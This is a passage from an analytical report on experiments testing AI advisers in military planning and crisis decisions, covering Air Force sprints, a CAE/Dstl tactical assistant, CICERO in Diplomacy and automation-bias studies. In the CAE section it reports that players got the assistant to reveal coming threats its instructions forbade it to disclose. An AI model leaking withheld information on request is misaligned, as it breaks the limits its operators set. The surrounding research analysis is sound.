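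The third sprint also did little to test the weakness that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, as events such as a closed airfield. A planner is told about a closed airfield but has to remember to ask about cloud over a target. The short, verified briefing package would also have helped, since restricting a model to a fixed set of checked facts is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations. Officials in a crisis have conflicting reports and no such package.

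The battle managers' comments are more encouraging about how people might use these tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An officer who can repair a flawed plan in two minutes loses much less time than in the calculation above, which assumes that every bad plan is discarded. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the second sprint had prompted thoughts of using satellites for jobs that would normally go to a reconnaissance plane, which might spare the plane a dangerous flight. GPT-4's list gave the George Mason deputies the same kind of help in thinking of options.

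However, Mucheberger admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. An officer without that training gets the most new ideas from the software but is the least able to spot a bad one. Ranking the software's suggestions and giving reasons for them may help, or it may make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

The Air Force's longer-term plans would leave people with less information on which to base their decisions. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguished a person in the loop, who helps build the decision, from a person on the loop, who makes the final choices from recommendations the computer has already sorted and ranked. Putting a person on the loop saves time, but someone who did not help build a plan has fewer chances to notice what it lacks.

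### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in one experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH. One tool proposed actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

The Air Force has published no accuracy figures for the event. Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans during the second week. By then the developers had revised the tools and the crews had practised with them, so either could explain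 the increase.

The most useful figure comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, because it describes people using the software rather than the software alone. With the tool, Sochia's team completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one task a week earlier. This is one person's account, and the team had a week of practice in between. Each task took about ten minutes with the tool, and if the tools ran as fast as those of 2025, people spent most of that time reading, checking and choosing. A gain of five or six times is much closer to the calculation with a human check than to the 400-fold figure.

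Errors can also carry forward when the tools are chained, because each one starts from the previous one's answer. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure is 73 per cent, and at 70 per cent each, it is 34 per cent. A person who checks the result between steps can stop an error from spreading, but checking uses up some of the time saved.

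Another sprint followed in July 2026, a date taken from a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). This time a Space Force officer led the crew, and new assessment software compared runs with and without the tools during the event. That should produce better data than the earlier sprints did, but Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no times or scores.

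Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems, in which battle managers weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". These problems would be much closer to a national crisis, but they would lack the checkable answers that the Air Force's accuracy scores depend on. Air Force markers would have to judge plans much as the experts in crisis games do.

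## Controlled experiments with and without AI advice

The Air Force sprints could not separate the software's effect from what the crews learned in two weeks of practice. A controlled experiment can, because the same people, or randomly chosen groups of similar people, do the same kind of task with and without the AI. Researchers have run few such experiments on military or crisis decisions, and those used small games and mostly inexperienced players. Their results were much less favorable to AI advisers than those of the sprints.

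### Ten people guarding a simulated site

CAE, a Canadian maker of military simulators, and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran the most careful of these experiments. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, whose ten participants were CAE employees with no military experience.

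Each player protected a fenced site beside a waterway with five units: a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Intruders, attacks, false alarms and environmental hazards appeared on a map. Players could send any unit to investigate a threat but had to send the right one to resolve it. For example, if the drone reported that a suspicious figure was a lost civilian, the player had to send the guard to help.

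Each player completed four runs. Two had five threats, one after another over ten minutes, and two had 14 threats that could overlap. In one run of each kind the player had an AI assistant, and in the other the assistant's window stayed on the screen but did nothing. The order of the runs varied between players, so practice did not systematically favour either condition.

The assistant had three parts, all built on OpenAI models from 2024:

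1. A planner. The o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, took about two minutes to write a plan for the whole scenario before play began. It knew the goals, units and rules, and could consult US Army manuals. Players never saw this plan.
2. A next-step adviser. The lighter o1-mini model read the event log as it changed and turned the plan into a suggestion, such as sending the guard to the lost civilian, within about ten seconds.
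3. A question answerer. GPT-4o replied to whatever the player typed, using the output of the other two.

The planner also received a list of the coming threats, which no real adviser would have. Its instructions forbade it to reveal them, but some players got the assistant to tell them what would happen next. The assistant did not help even with this advantage.

| Average per player | 5 threats, no assistant | 5 threats, assistant | 14 threats, no assistant | 14 threats, assistant |
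|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time to first investigation | 41 s | 48 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| Time looking at the map | 363 s | 269 s | 386 s | 312 s |
| Time looking at the assistant | – | 109 s | – | 92 s |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

With 14 threats, players investigated about two fewer each when they had the assistant. The ten players together investigated 94 of 140 threats with it and 117 without it, but they resolved almost the same number, 58 and 59. That is 62 per cent of the threats they investigated with the assistant, against 50 per cent without it. The assistant may have steered them towards threats they could deal with, or the extra threats they investigated without it may have come too late to resolve. Either way, investigating fewer threats matters because a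 commander who has not looked at a threat does not know whether it is a lost walker or an armed attacker.

The average investigation times exclude threats that players never reached, so they are less reassuring than they look.

Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable with and without the assistant. That fits the results for resolved threats but not for investigated threats, where the difference was large. Several of the paper's F values, which compare the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, are also inconsistent with the p-values printed beside them. For instance, an F of 0.37 appears with a p-value of .001, when the correct p-value would be about .55. The paired tests, which compare each player's own results with and without the assistant, are more reliable. For investigated threats with 14 on the map, the paired test implies a loss of about 1.1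 to 3.5 threats per player, with 95 per cent confidence. The evidence on resolved threats is weaker, because a study of ten players could easily have missed a gain or loss of up to about two resolved threats per player.

### The cost of reading advice

An eye tracker below the screen recorded how long each player looked at the map, the event messages and the assistant. Players spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less for the map and the messages. The average player answered about four of the assistant's yes-or-no prompts per run and typed about one question of their own, so nearly all the time spent on the assistant went to reading what it wrote unprompted.

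With 14 threats on the map, players spent 92 seconds on the assistant and investigated 2.3 fewer threats, or one fewer for every 40 seconds of reading. If the loss is proportional to reading time, an assistant that took only 20 seconds to read would reduce the number investigated by about half a threat. With five threats, players spent even longer on the assistant but missed only two of 50 in total. Reading advice has little effect on how much people get done when they have time to spare, but it reduces it when they are busy, which is also when they most want help.

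Distraction is the most likely explanation, but some players may have waited for a suggestion before acting. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations because the researchers varied whether players had an assistant, not how much they read. Testing an assistant that showed only one line at a time would help.

Players' trust in the assistant fell from 70 out of 100 with five threats to 52.5 with 14, and their ratings of its reliability fell from 79.5 to 62. However, they did not look at it significantly less, possibly because new text on a screen is hard to ignore.

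Each CAE player had to watch the map, read the advice and give the orders. Reading advice would also take attention in a crisis committee, but one member could read the adviser's output and pass on what matters while the others keep talking. In the CIA's Snow Globe game, each player had an assistant, so every player had to spend attention on reading. Nobody appears to have compared the two arrangements.

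### What a better model would fix

Price and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. The assistant wrote dense text in full sentences, in a plain command-line window. It had no data on where the units were, so it could rank threats only by their descriptions, not by how soon help could arrive. The task was also simple, and an adviser could add little because the player met every threat by sending a suitable unit and leaving it there. The players were novices who had to learn the game and the assistant at the same time.

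Better models would remove only some of these problems. The assistant told one player that the main entrance was on the north side of the site, where there is water. It told another that more armed units were available, though the player had only one, as specified in the assistant's instructions. Models have improved a good deal since 2024, and current ones should make fewer such mistakes. They should also be better at keeping the coming threats secret, since Price and colleagues already found that newer models followed that instruction more reliably.

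A better model would not have the patrol boat's location unless someone connected it to the map. It could write shorter advice, but only if its designers asked for that, and the player would still have to look away from the map to read it. No model can add much to a task where the answer is nearly always to send the nearest suitable unit. Most of the obstacles in this experiment came from the design of the system and the task, so repeating it with a 2026 model and changing nothing else would probably give a smaller loss but not a large gain.

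The simplicity of the task also limits how far the results apply to national crises. Advisers can help most when people overlook options, as the George Mason deputies did, and the CAE game had few options to overlook.

### Advice on moves and messages in Diplomacy

Results were more encouraging in the board game Diplomacy, which is more demanding. Seven players control the great powers of Europe, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to do well, but allies can betray one another. Meta's CICERO, an AI system from 2022, plays the game very well and negotiates in ordinary language. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO into an adviser that suggested what moves to make and what messages to send to other players.

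Researchers ran 12 games with 41 human players, some experienced and some who had never played. CICERO filled the other seats, about half of the total. Each turn, the software randomly gave each human player advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither. The researchers then used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result, to predict how many points a player gained or lost in a turn.

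Turns without advice went about 0.05 points worse. Turns with both kinds of advice went best, and turns with advice on messages alone went worse than average. Each person played about 26 turns, so if the effect added up, a player who never had advice would finish about 1.3 points behind, a meaningful gap in a game where players typically start with three or four points. But Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell from the paper whether any of these effects differ from zero.

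Random assignment rules out the explanation that better players simply asked for more advice. But the assignment switched every turn, and a good move in one turn improves a player's position in the next, when the player may have no advice. Turns without advice therefore get some of the benefit of earlier advice, which would make the adviser look less useful than it was.

Novices accepted 32.6 per cent of the suggested moves and experienced players 6.4 per cent. Both groups accepted few of the suggested messages. Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help even those who do not follow it, because it informs their own choices. That may be true, but acceptance rates understate how far players and the adviser agreed. At the start of a turn, novices' draft moves already matched about 80 per cent of the suggested ones, and players have no reason to accept a move they have already drafted.

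In five games where novices had both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, compared with the usual three or four. In the other four games, novices finished with more points than they started with. This comparison is less rigorous than the regression because its baseline is typical games, not novices who played without advice.

CICERO was both adviser and opponent, and it won eight of the 12 games itself. Its advice relied on its predictions of how players would behave, which are very accurate for other copies of CICERO but less certain for people. In a crisis wargame, an adviser that does well against an AI playing Beijing may likewise owe some of its success to how well it predicts another AI, particularly if one company's model plays both parts.

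The adviser sometimes recommended attacking a neighbour that the player wanted as an ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that it pursued the best moves for one power and ignored what the player hoped to gain from cooperating. Experienced players found it short-sighted in complicated positions for similar reasons. In a real crisis, advice that serves a country's immediate position could damage a coalition that the country needs the following week, and a score that counts only that country's gains would not show the damage.

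### Two advisers and thirty seconds to decide

In Gu and colleagues' study, players could see fairly quickly whether a move had worked. In many crises, the result arrives late and depends on several decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what people learn from a bad result after getting advice from two advisers.

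In one experiment, players commanded a carrier group with five aircraft in a video game lasting up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft should defend the carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Both AIs had learned the game by trial and error in simulation, and neither was a language model. Players had 30 seconds to decide while the battle continued. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, who each played six games.

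The advice was deliberately imperfect. The defence adviser tended to recommend launching several aircraft at once, as soon as the enemy appeared. Players scored best when they waited and launched gradually, because each aircraft lasted only two minutes. To play well, they had to notice this and overrule the adviser on timing.

After a bad game, many players kept the same approach to defence and instead delayed their attack, which had much less effect on the score. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser, because the score came only at the end and did not show which decision had caused it. Players also became more cautious overall after heavy defeats, although this shift was statistically significant only for the most extreme scores.

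Holding back the attack does not necessarily show that a player blamed an adviser, because it also keeps aircraft in reserve for defence. After each game, the researchers asked players which adviser had given bad suggestions, but the analysis does not use their answers, which could have shown whether they did. Everyone had both advisers in every game, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice helped.

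Even so, the result is relevant to running a crisis game. A team whose plan fails in turn two may discard the adviser that gave a sound intelligence estimate and keep the one that misjudged the enemy. Organisers could reduce this risk by recording which advice the team relied on for each decision and reviewing the record before the next turn.

### Reading about the AI or practising with it

Researchers running a fair trial must also decide how much to teach players about the adviser beforehand. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing people, with 20 in each group. One group read a six-page document on how the AI worked and what it was good at, another played a practice round with it, and the third learned only how to give it commands.

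The AI teammate flew a second aircraft by fixed rules. The human and the AI searched a map for targets, and identifying a hostile target's weapons meant flying within their range. The AI's aircraft could take more damage, so it was the obvious choice for the dangerous work. Both prepared groups assigned it that work earlier than the third group, which caught up in later rounds.

The average scores were almost identical: 1,287 for the group that read the document, 1,295 for the group that practised and 1,275 for the group with neither. But with 20 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 200 points (nearly one standard deviation) or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

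People who had read the document assigned nearly all the risk to the AI. This reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to use the setting that let the AI choose its own priorities, because they had already seen what it would do. Those who had not practised often avoided it, saying they did not understand it. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation.

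The main lesson for trials of crisis advisers is that teams that first use the adviser in turn one are still learning how to use it when the crisis is most urgent, so a short game would measure their learning as much as the effect of the advice. The CAE players had only a brief introduction to their assistant, which may partly explain why it did not help them.

### A crisis simulation with results too good to use

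One experiment comes much closer to a national crisis than the others, and its results would be the best evidence in the field if they were reliable. *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams of three experts managing chemical spills in a simulated city for an hour with help from five AI agents. One agent predicted how the chemicals would spread, another planned the logistics, and a third criticised the team's plans.

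The paper reports about 185 casualties when the experts worked alone, 240 when the AI agents worked alone, and 113 when a human commander could only accept or reject a finished AI plan. Casualties fell to about 32 when people and AI agents shared the work and could reassign tasks. The experts also rated this arrangement as by far the least tiring.

The paper reports recruiting six experts and averaging each result over 20 runs. Three of the four arrangements needed a full team or at least a commander, so the six experts would have had to fill 60 or more hour-long runs, since the same teams also tested three reduced versions of the system. If all three experts on a team sat through every run, each person would have played for at least 30 hours. The paper does not explain how the experts managed this, in what order they played or whether the spills changed between runs, and a team would know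 the scenario well by its twentieth run.

The effect is also suspiciously large. The gap between shared work and the accept-or-reject arrangement is about 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for the large effect in the CAE experiment. The experts reported a workload of 25 out of 100 while managing a chemical disaster, lower than the 39 that CAE's novices reported for five threats that arrived one at a time. The paper also labels its figure of the teams' reactions to a surprise explosion a "placeholder". This does not prove that the runs did not happen, but the casualty figures are too doubtful to rely on until the researchers publish the records of each run.

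The design is still worth copying because it separates people who approve a finished AI plan from people who build the plan with the AI. The Air Force wants to move its battle managers towards approving finished plans, and no reliable experiment has compared the two arrangements.

### What a test in a crisis game would need

A Scale AI brief recommends that the Pentagon's deputy secretary immediately order wargames comparing staffs with and without AI tools, under a common framework set by the Joint Staff. The comparisons should measure planning speed, the quality of the plans, how many risks a staff spots and how it performs under pressure. The proposal is a sensible start, but the brief does not specify how to assign staffs to the tools, who should mark the plans, or what help the staffs without AI should have.

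Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College in which 14 students analysed a mission by hand in about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours. The manual analysis used up to 70 person-hours and the AI-assisted one used four. But the exercise was run only once, with teams of very different sizes and no random assignment. The AI-assisted briefing was scored on how closely it matched the human one, and it got 60 per cent overall and 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. This score gives the AI no credit for finding something the students had missed, which is the main reason to want an adviser.

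The comparison group is the most important choice, because a real committee, unlike the George Mason deputies, already has a staff to help it. An experiment could separate the possible reasons for an improvement with four groups:

| What the team gets | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The briefing papers only | Whether any help is better than none |
| A printed list of things that crisis plans often leave out | Whether the AI does more than jog the memory |
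| An extra staff officer with the same papers | Whether the AI does more than a capable person |
| An AI adviser with the same papers | – |

Organisers who can run only two groups should probably compare the AI adviser with the extra staff officer, which is closest to the choice a government faces. They should also judge the teams by their decisions, not by their opinions of the help. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people rated AI advisers above human ones, but that neither kind changed what people did when their choices carried real rewards.

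Recruiting enough players is feasible if each team plays two crises, one with the AI adviser and one without. With separate groups, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 teams in each, or 126 in all. When each team plays both ways, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*) standard deviations, where *n* is the number of teams and *r* is the correlation between a team's two scores. If *r* is 0.5, 32 teams are enough to detect the same half-standard-deviation difference. With six players per team, that means 192 people instead of 756.

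If each team plays twice, once with the adviser and once without, the organisers need two crises of similar difficulty, and half the teams must start with the adviser, as in the CAE experiment. A team that starts with the adviser may remember the questions it tends to ask, such as those about evacuation, and use them in the second crisis. That would make the adviser look less useful than it is, as in the Diplomacy games. If the benefit is much bigger in the first crises than in the second, carry-over is the likely reason.

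The experiments already run also suggest that teams should practise with the adviser before the first crisis, and that screen records can show how much of the discussion the adviser took up. The scripted opponent from the CSIS randomised games would suit this trial too, although it could not respond to a team's actions. Blind markers would need criteria fixed in advance.

By the time a government had recruited 32 teams for a trial, the model they tested would be out of date. Organisers could get round this by planting errors at random in some of the adviser's answers and measuring separately how much sound advice helps and how much bad advice hurts. Suppose sound advice raises a team's score by *g* points, bad advice lowers it by *c*, and reading any advice lowers it by *d*. The adviser raises the average score only if the share of its advice that is wrong stays below (*g* − *d*)/(*g* + *c*).

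If sound advice gains a team 10 points, bad advice loses it 40 and reading the advice loses it nothing, the adviser helps as long as it is wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. If reading the advice loses the team 3 points, the limit drops to 14 per cent. A later model would make fewer errors, and the organisers could check its error rate against the same limit without bringing back the teams. They would still need to repeat the trial now and then, because people who see fewer errors may stop looking for them. This is a form of automation bias, and it would make each remaining error lose more points.

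## When people follow, ignore or misuse AI advice

People benefit from an AI adviser's good advice only if they accept it, and its errors do less harm when people catch them. Researchers have studied both responses by giving cadets, serving personnel and members of the public simpler choices than those in a crisis game, such as whether an aircraft is hostile or whether to approve a strike, and varying the source of the advice. The military participants were usually more inclined to ignore an AI's advice than to follow it.

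### The arithmetic of advice

Suppose a person picks one of two answers, only one of which is right, then sees an AI's answer and may switch to it. The advice makes a difference only when the two disagree:

Team accuracy = human accuracy + (chance of switching when the AI is right and the human wrong × how often that happens) − (chance of switching when the AI is wrong and the human right × how often that happens)

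If a person is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the AI will be right and the person wrong in 24 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.3). The person will be right and the AI wrong in 14 per cent (0.2 × 0.7). If the person switches to the AI's answer half the time in each kind of disagreement, the team will be right 75 per cent of the time (70 + 12 − 7).

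The table repeats the calculation for other switching habits and for an AI that is right only half the time.

| AI's accuracy | Person switches when AI is right | Person switches when AI is wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 75% |

A person who switches to the AI's answer half the time, regardless of whether its advice is good, does worse than the stronger AI alone because they reject half of its good corrections. With the weaker AI, switching this way lowers the person's accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent. But someone who can usually tell the weaker AI's good advice from its bad reaches 75 per cent, the same as an indiscriminate switcher with the much better AI.

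Automation bias increases the team's losses in this sum, and algorithm aversion reduces its gains. Both kinds of error have led to deaths. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the output of the ship's Aegis combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In 2003 the US Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute those accidents partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

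Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose the AI in the example improves from 80 to 95 per cent accuracy. If the person still switches 80 per cent of the time for good advice and 20 per cent for bad, the team reaches 92.1 per cent. If the person instead follows all the bad advice, the team reaches only 89.3 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 86.4 per cent it reached with the weaker AI, but they count all errors equally, and in a crisis one of the few remaining errors could be a false report of an attack.

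### Cadets and members of the public

Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors in future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did an online experiment for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 nine-country survey.

Participants had to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, a "team member" gave a recommendation after the participant had answered, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its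 recommendation was right. They measured automation bias and aversion in the five easier rounds, in which participants had enough visual information to check the AI's answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with an AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

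The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and that their trust was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched the adviser's reliability.

The first conclusion is well supported, but eyesight and practice may explain much of the result. The public scored close to chance in practice, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend an answer. The cadets could more often see that the AI was wrong. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

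The second conclusion needs evidence that the cadets also accepted good advice, since a person who ignored every recommendation would have no automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, in about 44 and 45 per cent of rounds respectively. These figures appear to include people who had already given the right answer. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, which is about the total number of easy rounds with an AI, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI was right in roughly 258 of them, and the researchers counted 229 as aversion. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, about 200 of those 229 were cases of agreement. The experiment therefore shows little about whether cadets were more or less averse to AI than other people.

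The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), while the public's rates barely differed. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it couldn't help the cadets here because the researchers made the well-tested advisers wrong as often as the others. All the advisers were right about half the time, like the weaker AI in the table. A person who is right 77 per cent of the time and cannot tell good advice from bad would do better to ignore such an adviser.

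Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but their experiment compared two existing groups without training anyone. The public sample also dates from 2022, before many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap does not matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but deciding whether to believe an AI might require it. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after controlling for group membership, so something else about the cadets may have protected them.

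### The Israeli experiment on Bruce Schneier's blog

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, describes a military experiment separate from the West Point study. The 2,015 participants in this experiment were Israeli military personnel, who made simulated targeting decisions with a close replica of a real AI system. The security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduced the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026) in August.

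The researchers are almost certainly Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes an experiment by the three with the same findings. They also lead the University of Haifa's project *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which planned a survey experiment on military personnel.

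Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. A reader of Schneier's blog who had read the paper noted that the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

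These results measure how willing people were to strike, not whether their decisions were right. An officer who wants stronger evidence before killing civilians on a machine's recommendation may be prudent rather than averse to AI. More detail made people more receptive to the AI, which improves decisions only if approval rises more for sound recommendations than for unsound ones. However, according to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation, so they may have improved judgement as well as trust.

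Another reader of the blog objected that the finding seems to conflict with reports from Gaza that Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. Even if it was right, the experiment's finding could also be accurate, because people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than operators with a long queue of targets and a commander waiting.

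### Labels that made no difference

Australian researchers tested whether officer cadets would act on an AI's labels when they could see the scene for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe sessions in August and September 2024 with 81 cadets, who played a gunner covering a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. The stranger carried a gun in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong.

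Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference, although the cadets had plenty of room to improve. In one set of clips, the researchers' estimates imply that cadets made the correct decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger held a camera. Correct labels should have helped most in the camera clips, yet they had no measurable effect there. Because the sample was small, the study could have missed a change of up to about ten percentage points.

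Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and suspect that some therefore ignored them altogether. They also suggest that people trust their own eyes over a machine's account of the same scene. If so, the experiment is a poor guide to how a crisis committee would behave. Committee members rely on reports and cannot check an AI's summary by looking at the strait or the reef themselves, so they might follow it more readily than the cadets followed the labels.

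### What earlier studies asked

Three earlier studies are often cited as evidence of how officials treat AI. They addressed different questions, and none tested advice during a crisis.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, presented US national security experts with written crises between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Of the three studies, this one has the participants most like a president's advisers, though answering a survey carries none of the consequences of a real decision. The result also suggests that, in trials of AI advisers, a team might act more cautiously simply because it knows that an AI wrote its intelligence summary, even if a human analyst would have written the same words. Organisers could separate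 the effect of knowing the source from the effect of the text by giving some teams the AI's text under a human analyst's name.

Horowitz and Kahn studied how reliance on AI changes with knowledge of it, using the 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults from which Kahn and colleagues took their public sample. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching to the AI's answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

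The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but not how well they did so. The AI was right half the time and the average participant got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, so a typical person neither gained nor lost much by switching answers. There is also little data at the top of the scale, which ran to roughly 0.9. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31.

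People switched to the AI's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft, so pressure seems to increase reliance a little. When advisers were described as thoroughly tested, a human analyst was more persuasive than an AI, but when they were described as half-tested, people preferred the AI.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that measured only stated trust. Lushenko asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to imagine a large war in which the Army adopted a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated nine profiles of the technology, which varied at random in purpose, precision, degree of human control, civilian deaths, soldiers saved and other features.

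On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control, 0.59 when the AI acted alone, and 0.47 when the technology killed the most civilians. In a clear expression of algorithm aversion, one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

The article is about trust in AI for strategic deliberation, but the profiles describe a weapon or sensor in battle. Lushenko argues that officers probably draw on the same considerations at every level of war, and invites other researchers to test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Before rating a system, the officers knew how many civilians had died and how much the system had helped. Someone who receives advice in a crisis has to decide whether to trust it before knowing these outcomes. Lushenko acknowledges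 that the survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of crisis decisions.

### Training, sources and a first opinion

Three remedies for poor reliance on AI advice come up repeatedly: training people about AI, showing them the sources behind its advice, and having them form their own view first. The evidence for each is thin, and some of it suggests side effects.

The West Point result is encouraging for training, but the evidence is indirect. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, which is a reason for caution about short courses. But they compared different people, so their result does not show that teaching someone a little about AI would raise their reliance on it. Researchers could easily test this by randomly assigning cadets to no course, a one-hour course or a full term, then having them all identify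 aircraft.

Training courses usually warn that AI makes mistakes, and the Australian cadets show how this might go wrong. A warning that makes people discount all advice equally lowers both switching rates in the formula, and halving both rates halves the adviser's effect. A discerning user's gain from the 80 per cent AI would fall from 16.4 points to 8.2, and an indiscriminate user's loss from the 50 per cent AI would fall from 10 points to 5. General warnings therefore reduce both the harm from bad advisers and the benefit from good ones. A warning about a particular weakness, such as missing weather data, would give people a reason to doubt the recommendations that weakness affects.

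Showing the AI's sources has the most direct support, from the Israeli experiment, and the one experienced prompter in the CIA's Snow Globe game asked for sources without being told to. However, Kahn and colleagues point to research that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, and that the most effective designs get people to verify the AI's output themselves. A link to one paragraph of a briefing paper is more likely to prompt that check than a page of reasoning, which also takes attention from the crisis. That loss of attention seemed to be what hurt players in the CAE experiment.

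In the aircraft experiments, every participant used the third remedy, answering before seeing the advice, and then saw a reminder of that answer. People still followed wrong advice, so answering first does not fully protect against it. The experiments cannot show how much it helped, because nobody saw the advice first. Answering first may also lead people to defend their answer against good advice. Kahn and colleagues note that confidence in one's first answer could explain some of what they counted as aversion.

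A crisis game could adopt the procedure with little extra work, since the George Mason deputies already wrote down a preferred response before each discussion. If players did this before opening the adviser and again afterwards, organisers would have a record of every change of mind. If organisers also planted errors, they could estimate both switching rates.

### Lost skill and blurred responsibility

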